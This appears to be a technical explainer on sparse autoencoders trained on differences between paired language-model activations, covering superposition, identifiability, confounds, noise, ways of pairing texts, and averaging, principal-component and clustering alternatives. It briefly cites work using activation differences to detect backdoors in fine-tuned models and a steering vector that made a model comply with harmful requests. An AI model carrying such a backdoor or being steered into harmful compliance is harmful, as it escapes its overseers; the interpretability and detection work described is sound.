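# Sparse autoencoders trained on differences between paired activations

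## Activations, concept directions and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds a vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, use SAEs to break down the vectors inside language models. They hope that each direction will match something a person can name, such as "written in French" or "refuses the request". They usually train the SAE on these vectors directly, but since 2025 several groups have trained it on differences between pairs of vectors instead. Each pair comes from a model processing two related texts, or from two versions of a model processing the same text. The researchers subtract one vector from the other and repeat this for thousands of pairs. They want a small set of directions, each representing one concept that changed within the pairs.

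### Activations and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. This vector has 960 entries in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, and 4,096 in the larger Llama 3.1 8B. An activation carries information about its token and the text before it, so the same word has different activations in different contexts.

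Researchers studying activations therefore have to choose which layer and tokens to use, and their choices vary. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) uses one activation per text, taken from the final token after the final layer. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation of every token in a response at one chosen layer, so each response supplies many vectors.

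Steering changes a model's activations while it runs by adding a vector to the activation at some layer. The later layers then compute from z + αv, where z is the original activation, v the steering vector and α the strength. Hiramatsu and colleagues scale v to length 1 and set α to a chosen fraction of the average length of an activation at that layer. If that average is 50 and the fraction is 0.4, the added vector has length 20.

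*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that steering methods differ in where they read activations and where they add the steering vector. Activation Addition takes the difference between the activations of two contrasting prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition takes the difference between the last-token activations in each of many pairs, averages these differences into a difference-in-means vector, and adds that vector at every token position during generation. Such vectors often work, but they can encode more than the intended concept. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite earlier research in which steering with a "happiness" vector also made a model comply with harmful requests.

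### Concepts as directions

Most of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which Joshi and colleagues write as

z = Ac.

Here z is the activation, c is a list of numbers giving the value of each concept in the text, and A is a matrix whose column k is the direction of concept k. The activation is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its concept's value.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider concepts to be almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Only the last step, from concept values to activation, is linear. The best-known illustration of this linearity comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

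If the equation z = Ac holds, it explains why steering can work. Adding λ times column k of A to an activation z gives A(c + λeₖ), where eₖ has a 1 in place k and zeros elsewhere. This is the activation of a text with the same concepts, except that the value of concept k is higher by λ. A steering vector that mixes several columns raises several concepts at once, which is one possible explanation of the happiness case.

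The hypothesis is an approximation and probably does not cover every feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent findings of interpretable features whose geometry is more complicated than a single direction. A single column of A would not fully represent such a feature.

### More concepts than dimensions

A vector space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more concepts than that. In superposition, the model stores concepts along directions that overlap slightly, which works because most concepts are absent from most texts. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three.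 When the features were sparse, meaning usually zero, it kept more than two, along overlapping directions.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Place three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

- a₁ = (1, 0)
- a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

We can read concept i from an activation by taking the inner product with aᵢ and applying the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. If only concept 1 is present, with value 2, the activation is (2, 0) and the three inner products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU changes these to 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct values, so two dimensions represent three concepts without error here.

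The scheme fails when concepts occur together. With concepts 1 and 2 both present at value 1, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the readings for concepts 1 and 2 are half their true values. With all three present at value 1, the directions sum to zero. A text with none of the concepts has the same activation, so no method of reading the activation can tell the two texts apart.

Under superposition, the matrix A in z = Ac has more columns than rows. Many different lists c then produce the same activation z, so finding the true c requires a further assumption. The usual one is sparsity, meaning that the true c has few nonzero entries.

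### The ordinary sparse autoencoder

In a trained language model both A and c are unknown. An SAE tries to learn both from a large pile of unlabelled activations. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a code f, a list of numbers called latents, most of them zero:

f = σ(Ez + b).

The decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation:

ẑ = Df + b′.

E and D are matrices, b and b′ are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets many entries to zero. Each row of E works as a detector for one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction. An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make this loss small:

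‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ pushes more latents to zero. If training succeeds, the columns of D match the columns of A, and the code f matches the concept list c.

The common variants differ in how they produce the zeros. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on the sparsity penalty to make more latents zero. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each input and zeroes the others, so it doesn't need the penalty. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the Bk largest values across a batch of B inputs, so one input may use more latents than another. After training, it applies a fixed threshold instead.

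The three directions above can serve as both the rows of E and the columns of D in a tiny ReLU SAE with zero offsets and λ = 0.1. For the activation (1.9, 0.2), the inner products are 1.90, −0.78 and −1.12, so the code is (1.9, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is 1.9a₁ = (1.9, 0). One of the three latents accounts for nearly all of the vector, leaving an error of 0.2 in the second coordinate. The reconstruction loss is 0.2² = 0.04 and the sparsity penalty is 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19, for a total of 0.23.

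### Why the learned directions may not be the concepts

The loss rewards a good copy and a short code. Neither is the same thing as finding the true directions.

Suppose two concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE has two latents with encoder rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and decoder columns (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Both latents are active for either concept, and neither decoder column points along a concept, yet the reconstruction is perfect. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result, using an approximate loss that treats concepts as occurring one at a time. When latents outnumber concepts, many settings reach zero reconstruction loss under this approximation, and some of them recover no true concepts.

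The sparsity penalty rules out this solution, since it uses two latents where one would do. But the penalty can also favour a single latent for a mixture of concepts. Suppose the two concepts often appear together, each at value 1, and decoder columns must have length 1. Two separate latents then add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while a single latent pointing halfway between the concepts reconstructs the same activation and adds only √2, about 1.41. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

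SAEs also split concepts across latents, which Tang and colleagues illustrate with dogs. Ideally, one latent would be active for every breed. In feature absorption, one latent is active only for Border Collies, while another is active for golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds. Someone who took the second latent to represent all dogs would miss every Border Collie, and steering with it might push the model towards some breeds and not others.

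Training can also get stuck above the lowest possible loss. In another of their examples, one latent is active for two concepts and outputs the average of their directions, while the other latent is never active. The loss is 1 when it could be 0, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces it.

It is harder to establish how often this happens in practice. Tang and colleagues built artificial activations of 768 dimensions from 1,000 known concepts, each absent 99% of the time, and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents on them. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs each recovered about 85% of the concept directions with a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The ReLU SAE recovered none at that threshold. So the ambiguity does not prevent every SAE from recovering most of the concepts, at least on data that fit the linear hypothesis exactly. In a real language model the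 true directions are unknown, so researchers have to rely on other evaluations, which can mislead. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Practical tests have been discouraging too, though researchers disagree about why. Wu and colleagues (2025) evaluated 500 concepts and found that simple baselines beat an SAE at detecting a given concept, and that prompting beat it at steering. Joshi and colleagues take results like these as a hint that SAE latents entangle several concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Position*, that a reconstruction holds less information than the original activation, and that prompting does well because developers train chat models to follow instructions. They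 think SAEs are still good for finding concepts nobody had thought to list. Both explanations could be true, and the test scores alone are not enough to tell them apart.

### Identifiability, and a change of training data

Ordinary SAEs are not identifiable. A method is identifiable if, given enough data, it provably recovers the true underlying concepts, apart from harmless ambiguities such as order and scale. Order is harmless because it makes no difference whether "French" is latent 7 or latent 12. Scale is harmless because doubling a direction and halving its weight leaves their product unchanged. Without identifiability, two training runs can return different sets of directions that fit the data equally well.

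Identifiability concerns only the directions. A method could recover a concept's direction perfectly even if the model did not use that direction to produce its output. Shi and colleagues therefore treat recovery and causal use as separate claims. For causal use, they require an intervention, such as steering, that changes the model's behaviour through the claimed pathway.

Every proof of identifiability rests on assumptions about the data, and training an SAE on the differences between paired activations makes those assumptions easier to meet. An ordinary SAE has to separate all the concepts in its training texts at once, and there may be far more of them than the activation has dimensions. Two texts that share most of their concepts differ in only a few, so an SAE trained on the difference between their activations has fewer concepts to separate.

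Joshi and colleagues first circulated this idea in February 2025. They called their SAE the sparse shift autoencoder and proved that it is identifiable under stated conditions. On 30 June 2025, two posts on the AI Alignment Forum, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) and *SAE on activation differences* (Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, 2025), described SAEs trained on the differences between the activations of a base model and its chat version. That October, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to pairs of responses that people had compared, using text embeddings (vectors that summarise a whole text) instead of a chat model's activations. The following May, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) used differences between a base model and a fine-tuned one. In September 2026, Hiramatsu and colleagues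 used a difference SAE to decompose steering vectors.

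## What subtracting paired activations removes and what it leaves

Subtracting paired activations can remove only what the two have in common. How much they share depends on the model, the tokens at which the activations are read, and how the researcher chose the pair.

### The cancellation

Take two texts on the same topic, of which only the first is polite. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, we can write their activations as

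z₁ = m + s + Bc₁ + ε₁

z₂ = m + s + Bc₂ + ε₂.

Here m is the static component, which nearly all activations at the layer contain, and s is the shared component, such as the topic. The columns of B are the directions of the concepts that can change within a pair, and c₁ and c₂ give the values of those concepts in the two texts. The noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ stand for everything else in the activations. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

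z₁ − z₂ = B(c₁ − c₂) + (ε₁ − ε₂).

Subtraction removes both m and s and leaves the changed concepts and the noise. Another pair may have a different topic, but that topic also cancels as long as both texts share it. Joshi and colleagues derive the same result without the noise terms, and illustrate it with short descriptions of two frames, one pretty, pink, round and matte, and the other ugly, grey, round and metallic. Each description involves about five concepts, but only three change.

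A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose activations have three entries and the parts are:

- static offset: (40, 0, 0)
- topic: (0, 3, 0)
- target concept: (0, 1, 2)
- confound: (0, 0, 1)

The first text has all four parts, so its activation is (40, 4, 3). The second has only the offset and the topic, so its activation is (40, 3, 0). The difference vector is (0, 1, 3).

The offset accounts for 98% of the squared length of the first activation, and the two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting them removes the offset completely but leaves the target plus the confound. The confound is easy to miss because the difference, (0, 1, 3), has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the target, (0, 1, 2). Steering with (0, 1, 3) would still add the whole confound along with the target.

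### Static components and the capacity of an SAE

An ordinary SAE needs no latents for an exactly constant offset, because its decoder bias b′ can supply it. A large component that always has the same direction but varies in size from token to token is more of a problem.

Language models do have such components. Massive activations are unusually large values in a few entries of the activation at a few token positions, and other tokens attend heavily to those positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied their effect on SAEs in ten language models. Even after subtracting the mean activation, they found that 70% to 99.9% of the remaining variance in the middle layers lay along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most.

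Delisle and Tan then trained TopK SAEs with up to 64 active latents per token. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, fewer than 3% of tokens had unusually large activations. On those tokens, about 63 of the 64 active latents had decoder directions at least slightly aligned with the first principal component (a squared cosine of 0.01 or more), which left about one latent for everything else about the token.

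A single latent pointing along the component would have been enough, but TopK training doesn't favor that solution. Suppose the vector to rebuild is (12, 0). One latent with decoder direction (1, 0) can rebuild it with a value of 12. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also rebuild it with a value of 10 each, because their second entries cancel. Both solutions are exact and within the limit on active latents, so separate training runs can learn quite different latents. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run.

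To free capacity in the SAE, they removed the first principal component from every activation, trained the SAE on the rest, and added the component back afterwards. This made the important latents much more reproducible. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction error outside the component fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models.

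Delisle and Tan removed the large component from each activation separately and never trained an SAE on differences between paired activations. The closest they came was training crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct two activations jointly, but a crosscoder receives both activations rather than their difference. The claim that subtraction frees capacity in the same way is an inference from their results, and it assumes that both activations in a pair contain about the same amount of the large component.

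Pairing tokens at the same position should often meet this requirement. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value on the first principal component with the average value at that token's position. GPT-2's prediction loss barely changed, from 3.929 to 3.933, and the loss of Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 2.600. When they used the average over all positions instead, the losses rose to 4.728 and 4.610. So in these two models, position determines nearly all of the variation in this component that matters for prediction. This is not true of Qwen-2.5-7B, whose loss rose from 2.578 to 4.437 even with the averages for each position.

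A careless choice of tokens could leave a large offset in the difference. If one activation came from a first token with an offset of 400 and the other from a later token with an offset of 40, the difference in the example would be (360, 1, 3). The SAE would again mostly fit the static direction.

Subtraction also removes the topic, an advantage that does not depend on massive activations. Removing one fixed direction from every activation cannot do this, because topics vary and have many directions. In the example, leaving the topic out of a reconstruction adds 3² = 9 to the squared error, and leaving out the target adds 1² + 2² = 5. An ordinary SAE with too few latents for both would reduce its error more by representing the topic. A difference SAE needs no latents for the topic, so it can use them for the target.

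Subtraction also changes what a reconstruction score means. An SAE that misses the target concept makes a squared error of 5 whether it reconstructs the activation (40, 4, 3) or the difference (0, 1, 3), but that error is 0.3% of the activation's squared length and half of the difference's. Delisle and Tan found a similarly large gap in SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, which explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first principal component. A difference SAE with a lower score than an ordinary SAE may therefore still represent the concepts better.

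### Confounds

Subtraction also preserves any property that changes together with the target. In the example, a second pair in which only the target changed would have the difference (0, 1, 2), and comparing it with (0, 1, 3) would reveal the confound. If the target and the confound always changed together in the same proportion, every difference would lie along (0, 1, 3), and adding more such pairs would not separate them.

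Even simple paired data can contain confounds. Joshi and colleagues built a set of word pairs intended to differ only in gender, such as "heir" and "heiress" or "king" and "queen". In ten of the thirteen pairs they print as examples, the feminine word is longer. Some of the feminine words, such as "manageress", are also much rarer than their partners. An SAE trained on these pairs might learn a latent for gender, or one that mixes gender with length, rarity or the ending "-ess". Adding pairs in which the masculine word is longer or rarer would help separate gender from these confounds.

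### Tokens, lengths and positions

Length and rarity matter because activations encode a token's position and frequency. Delisle and Tan fitted linear regressions that predicted, from a token's activation, the logarithm of its position and the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. In all eight models they tested, the regressions explained at least 91% of the variance in each. So if the two tokens of a pair differ in position or frequency, their difference vector will also contain that difference.

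This is a problem for methods that use the final token of each text. If polite texts are usually longer, their final tokens come later, so position is confounded with politeness. The final token may also be a full stop in one text and a word in the other. Mismatches that vary randomly from pair to pair act as noise, which is less harmful than a confound because an SAE can represent them with separate latents or leave them out.

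Using every token requires choosing which token in one text to compare with which token in the other. Hiramatsu and colleagues point out that if the two tokens match, subtraction removes the information about the token and leaves the difference in context. If they don't match, the difference vector mixes the difference between the tokens with the difference in context.

When two texts differ by an edit in the middle, the tokens before the edit have identical activations because later text does not affect them. Their differences are zero and provide no training signal for the SAE. The change in word identity is largest at the edited token, so a later token that is the same in both texts, and at the same position, often shows more clearly how the edit changed the context.

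### When a concept's direction depends on its context

The cancellation assumes that a concept adds the same vector in every text. Suppose instead that politeness adds (0, 1, 2) in emails and (0, 3, 1) in poems. Subtraction still removes the topic, but it leaves the interaction between the topic and the concept, so the differences point in two directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.71. A difference SAE could learn a latent for each kind of text, or a single latent that fits neither very well.

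Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, measured this effect in 46 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector. One change they studied was from two to three, shown in images of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within each group, they paired every image showing two with a similar one showing three and subtracted one vector from the other. They computed the cosine similarity between each difference and the average of the others in its group. They also compared the differences in one group with the average from another, to test whether the direction carried over between groups.

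In an encoder trained only on labelled images, the average similarity was 0.45 to 0.59 within a group. Between groups, it was at most 0.05 wherever it could be distinguished from a baseline of random pairs. The encoder's directions for "one more finger" and "one more dot" were almost unrelated. SigLIP, which is trained on images with their captions, had higher similarities, at 0.65 to 0.86 within groups and 0.17 to 0.54 between them. Across all 46 encoders, the similarity within a group always exceeded the baseline for this change, while the similarity between groups exceeded it in 46.9% of cases.

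These are vision models, and the effect may be weaker in language models. Sonthalia and colleagues note that the phrases "3 fingers" and "the digit 3" both name the shared concept explicitly, whereas the corresponding images have no such common element. Even so, the result is a reason to collect pairs from several kinds of text and check whether a direction learned from one kind also fits the others.

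### Noise

A language model usually computes the same activation each time it reads the same text, so the noise here is not randomness in the model. It stands for details that the list of concepts leaves out, such as the exact wording. If each entry of the noise has variance σ² in both activations, and the correlation between the two is ρ, then the variance of the difference is

Var(ε₁ − ε₂) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

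When the noise in the two activations is uncorrelated (ρ = 0), subtraction doubles the noise variance. At ρ = 0.5 the difference is as noisy as a single activation, and at ρ = 0.9 it has a fifth of the variance. So subtraction reduces noise only when ρ is above 0.5.

Small amounts of noise add up over many entries. If an activation has 4,096 entries and σ² is 0.001 in each, the expected squared length of its noise is about 4.1. In a difference, it is about 8.2 if the noise in the two activations is unrelated, and about 0.8 if ρ is 0.9. The target concept in the example has a squared length of 5, so it would be smaller than the noise in the first case and much larger in the second.

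A subtle change in tone produces a short difference vector, but the noise does not shrink in proportion, so an SAE trained on such vectors may use some of its latents to fit noise. Hiramatsu and colleagues expect some of their decoder directions to fit noise, so they filter the directions after training.

### Ways of making pairs

The formula for noise also applies to topics. If the strength of a topic has variance τ² over all texts and correlation r within pairs, its variance in the differences is 2τ²(1 − r). When the two texts in every pair have the topic to the same degree, r is 1 and the topic cancels. If the texts are unrelated, r is 0 and the differences have twice the topic variance of the activations. Whether subtraction helps or harms therefore depends on the pairing. The algebra suggests the following for four common pairing methods.

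| Pairing | Should cancel | Likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal edits | Constant offset, topic, position and most wording | The edited word and whatever depends on it |
| Generated contrasts | Constant offset and most of the topic | Wording, length, and habits of whoever or whatever wrote the texts |
| Nearest-neighbour matches | Constant offset and the properties that dominate the distance | Anything without a close match, and often only part of the target |
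| Random pairs | Constant offset | Nearly everything else |

**Minimal edits** give the most control. Delisle and Tan made 32,000 prompts from ten sentence templates to study whether a model chooses "is" or "are". In one edit, they switched the subject between singular and plural, which changes the correct verb. In a control edit, they switched a different noun, which does not. They kept only examples with equal token length and corresponding words at the same positions. They used the prompts to copy latent values from one text to another, not to train an SAE on the differences, but the design would suit that purpose well. A latent that responded to both edits would represent plural nouns in general, while one that responded only to the first would represent the number of the subject. The disadvantage of minimal edits is that swapping one word in a template can change few concepts.

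**Generated contrasts** cover more concepts, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that a language model could write them cheaply. But the two texts usually differ in more than the intended concept, because a writer asked for a polite version may also make it longer or more formal. Some pairs may also be wrong. One of Joshi and colleagues' word lists is meant to vary only in language, yet its printed examples include "headmaster" and "headmistress", which are both English and differ in gender. A few such errors do little harm, but a difference the writer introduces consistently, such as extra length, is confounded with the intended concept.

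**Nearest-neighbour matching** needs no new texts. For each activation with the target concept, the researcher finds the most similar activation without it. Hiramatsu and colleagues do this for individual tokens. The method depends on the similarity measure, which can mislead when an activation has a large static component. Delisle and Tan cite a 2021 finding by Timkey and van Schijndel that a few entries dominate the cosine similarity between activations. Matched activations might then be similar in those entries but in little else.

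Choosing the closest match can also remove part of the target. In the example, suppose another candidate has the same topic, the confound and half of the target, so its activation is (40, 3.5, 2). This candidate is closer to (40, 4, 3) than (40, 3, 0) is. Subtracting it cancels the confound but also half of the target, leaving (0, 0.5, 1). Sonthalia and colleagues, who also match by distance, state that the method assumes distance reflects similarity in the concepts other than the target. But distance also reflects the target, so the method favours pairs in which the target changes little.

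**Random pairs** take the least work to collect. Joshi and colleagues say one can draw any two prompts from a dataset, since their method does not require pairs that differ in a single concept. But their benchmarks came with explicit contrastive pairs, so good results on these do not show that random pairs work equally well. How much subtraction removes depends on the dataset. Two short biographies of nurses have a lot in common, but two texts from the whole web may each involve 20 concepts and share none. Their difference then involves 40 concepts, which makes the SAE's task harder than if it were trained on the activations themselves.

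### The sign of a change

In an ordinary activation, a concept is often either absent or present to some degree, so a latent that is never negative can represent it. But in a difference between two activations, the concept's contribution can be positive or negative. In the example, the difference is (0, 1, 3) if the first text is polite and the second is not, and (0, −1, −3) if we swap the texts.

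A latent that passes through a ReLU can add only positive multiples of its decoder direction. With direction (0, 1, 3) and value 1, it rebuilds the first difference perfectly. The second would need a value of −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, leaving an error of 10. To represent both, the SAE needs another latent with direction (0, −1, −3). Delisle and Tan use the same construction in a proof, where latents with directions v and −v can together rebuild any positive or negative multiple of v. They also cite Sun and colleagues (2025), who found pairs of latents with opposing directions in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

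Using separate latents for increases and decreases in the same concept can double the number of latents and makes them harder to interpret. A researcher may label one latent "more polite" and another "more rude" without noticing that they describe one concept. Training also doesn't force the two directions to be exact opposites. If length increases in the pairs where politeness rises, but not in those where it falls, only the "more polite" latent will include length.

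A fixed order of subtraction avoids some of this. Hiramatsu and colleagues use latents that cannot be negative, and they always subtract the activation without the target from the activation with it. The target then changes in only one direction, so it needs only one latent. Other concepts may still rise in some pairs and fall in others, and each of these needs two latents.

Joshi and colleagues avoid partners. The encoder of their sparse shift autoencoder is affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) and has no ReLU, so its latents can be negative. This suits their word lists, where the order of the languages varies. "Doctor" comes before the German "arzt" in one pair, while the German "Lehrer" comes before "teacher" in another. One latent can represent both changes, with a positive value for one and a negative value for the other. The choice of sign is arbitrary, because reversing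 the signs of both the latent and its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction the same. Before steering with such a latent, a researcher has to use a few known pairs to check whether its decoder direction leads towards German or away from it.

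## Simpler uses of the same differences: averages, principal components, clusters and existing autoencoders

Researchers subtracted paired activations before anyone trained an SAE on the differences. Most wanted a single steering vector, so they reduced the differences to one direction. Others have since clustered the differences, or taken an SAE already trained on ordinary activations and compared its latents across pairs. These methods are simpler than training a difference SAE, so a difference SAE is worth training only if it provides something they don't.

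### One average from many pairs

The commonest reduction is the average. If pair i consists of activations xᵢ and yᵢ, then over N pairs

(1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ) = (1/N) Σ xᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ.

The left side is the mean of the differences and the right side is the difference of the means, so both equal the difference-in-means vector. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* that this holds when every pair has equal weight.

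The average difference doesn't depend on which text is paired with which. Suppose some entry of the activation is 5 and 9 in two polite texts, and 3 and 2 in two non-polite ones. Pairing them in that order gives differences of 2 and 7, and swapping the partners gives 3 and 6. The average is 4.5 both times. So matching helps an average only by making the two sets more alike overall, for instance by giving them the same mix of topics. A difference SAE is trained on the individual differences, which do depend on the pairing.

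The equality can fail under nearest-neighbour matching, because one text can be paired with several others. If both polite texts are paired with the 3, the differences are 2 and 6 and their average is 4.

Averaging also reduces noise. In the earlier example with 4,096 entries, the noise in one difference had an expected squared length of about 8.2. If the noise is unrelated from pair to pair, averaging 150 pairs divides this by 150, leaving about 0.05. Averaging does not reduce a confound that is present in every pair.

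Rimsky and colleagues' contrastive activation addition averages the differences over many pairs, so a property that differs in only a few of them contributes little to the resulting vector. Turner and colleagues' activation addition uses a single pair of prompts, so its vector contains everything that differs between the two.

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, give a clear example of how well such an average can steer a model. They wrote pairs of short sentences that differed only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". In each of six language models, they took the difference between the two activations at the verb and averaged it over 150 pairs. While the model translated a new sentence, they added a multiple of this average to the activations of the sentence's tokens to insert a negation,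 or subtracted it to remove one. They counted a translation as successful only if it changed polarity, stayed in the right language and otherwise kept its content.

In English sentences, the vector inserted a negation in 86.9% to 99.0% of cases, depending on the model, and removed one in 77.0% to 95.0%. Across the four languages tested, random vectors of the same length typically inserted no negations and removed at most 8%. The English vector also worked on French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences, but less consistently, with insertion rates as low as 48%.

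Even these closely matched pairs left a constant component in the difference. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, one entry accounted for 84% to 93% of the vector's squared length. When Nguyen and colleagues set that entry to zero and rescaled the vector, no success rate changed by more than four percentage points, so the entry had almost nothing to do with negation. They do not identify its cause. One possible cause is that "not" moves the verb one position later. The entry did not harm steering, but an SAE trained on these differences could reduce its squared error most by fitting that entry.

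### When pairs change different things

Averaging the differences works best when every pair changes the same concept. Suppose only politeness changes in six of ten pairs, giving the difference (2, 0), and only length changes in the other four, giving (0, 2). Steering with the average, (1.2, 0.8), makes a text both more polite and longer, although no pair changed both.

Principal components can sometimes separate politeness from length. In their work on representation engineering, Zou and colleagues use the first principal component of a set of differences as the steering direction. Without centring, this is the unit vector u that maximises Σ (u · dᵢ)², where dᵢ is the difference for pair i. For the ten pairs, the sum is 24 along politeness, 16 along length and about 21.5 along the average. The first component is therefore politeness, and the second, which must be perpendicular to it, is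 length.

This works because the two concepts in the example are perpendicular. Suppose instead that length adds (1.2, 1.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with politeness, and that each concept changes in five pairs. The first component then lies along (2, 1), the same line as the average. The second lies along (1, −2), which increases politeness while reducing length, so neither component matches the direction of either concept. Concept directions overlap under superposition, so this problem is likely to be common. Singular value decomposition, which Hiramatsu and colleagues compare with a difference SAE, has the same limitation.

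Principal components do benefit from subtraction. When texts with and without a concept are pooled, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues show that the covariance of their activations is

R = pR₊ + qR₋ + pq δδᵀ.

R₊ and R₋ are the covariances within the two groups, p and q are the groups' shares of the data, and δ is the difference-in-means vector. With equal groups, pq is 1/4, so if δ has length 2, the concept adds a variance of only 1 along δ. A topic with variance 4 in a perpendicular direction would then be the first principal component. Subtracting the activations in well-matched pairs cancels the topic but leaves δ in every difference.

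### What centring and a decoder bias remove

Principal component analysis usually begins by centring the data, which means subtracting the average from every vector. For differences, the average is the difference-in-means vector. In the original ten pairs, centring turns the politeness differences into (0.8, −0.8) and the length differences into (−1.2, 1.2). Both lie on a line along which politeness rises as length falls. If all ten pairs had changed politeness by the same amount, centring would have left only zeros.

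A difference SAE has the same problem if the researcher centres its training data. In the earlier example, the target was (0, 1, 2) and the confound was (0, 0, 1). If the target changes in every pair and the confound changes in half of them, the differences are (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 3). Their average is (0, 1, 2.5), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0, −0.5) and (0, 0, 0.5). An SAE trained on these vectors can learn the confound but not the target, because centring has removed the target from the data.

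A decoder bias can have this effect even without centring. The SAE reconstructs a difference as Df + b′, and the bias b′ that minimises the squared error makes the average error zero. At that point

v = D f̄ + b′,

where v is the difference-in-means vector and f̄ is the average code. Training can thus place v in the latents, in the bias, or partly in each. The sparsity penalty favours the bias, which costs nothing.

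For the ten pairs, with decoder columns of length 1 and no bias, separate latents for politeness and length give a penalty of 2λ per pair. If the bias is (2, 0), the six politeness pairs need no latent. The other four need (−2, 2), which one latent can supply with a penalty of 2.83λ, so the average over the ten pairs is 1.13λ. The penalty is therefore lower with a bias for politeness and a latent for "longer and less polite", and someone who interpreted only the latents would find neither politeness nor length on its own.

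Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues centred activations rather than differences. They found the 20 principal directions of positive-sentiment texts, then took a difference-in-means vector from a new set of reviews and measured how much of its squared length lay within those directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the share was 52.3% when they subtracted the positive texts' own average and 78.1% when they subtracted a centre shared with the negative texts. In OLMo-3-7B, the shares were 21.8% and 48.3%. But for political stance, the choice of centre barely changed the share in either model. How much centring removes therefore depends on whether the concept also varies among the texts that have it.

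The problem is worst when a researcher always subtracts in the same order and the target changes in every pair. The researcher can skip centring and fix the bias at zero, or keep the bias but interpret and test it like a decoder direction. A third option is to reverse the subtraction in a random half of the pairs, which brings the average close to zero, but latents that cannot be negative would then need two decoder directions for each concept.

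### Clustering the differences

Clustering keeps several directions without requiring them to be perpendicular. The k-means algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps. With the ten pairs and k = 2, it can find the centres (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are the average differences of the two subgroups.

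*The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) developed this into a general method for finding concepts. The method forms N random pairs from N inputs, using each input once on each side of the subtraction. It then runs k-means on the differences and treats each cluster centre as a concept direction. The only setting to tune is the number of clusters.

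Along some directions, most activations are near zero and a few are very large. These directions tend to produce many near-duplicate clusters. Cornet and colleagues therefore measure the skewness, or lopsidedness, of all the activations along each difference. They reverse the difference if the skewness is negative, and weight it by 1 divided by its skewness so that very lopsided directions have less influence on the cluster centres.

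Clustering was compared with other unsupervised methods on six encoders and language models for images, text and audio, with 6,144 directions in most comparisons. The tests covered 874 labelled attributes, such as a painting's artist or a word's part of speech, grouped into 20 tasks. For each attribute, a simple classifier was trained on each direction separately, and the lowest loss among these classifiers was the method's score. Clustering had the lowest loss of any unsupervised method on 13 of the 20 tasks. Its average rank was 1.65, compared with 2.65 for the best SAE, a TopK SAE.

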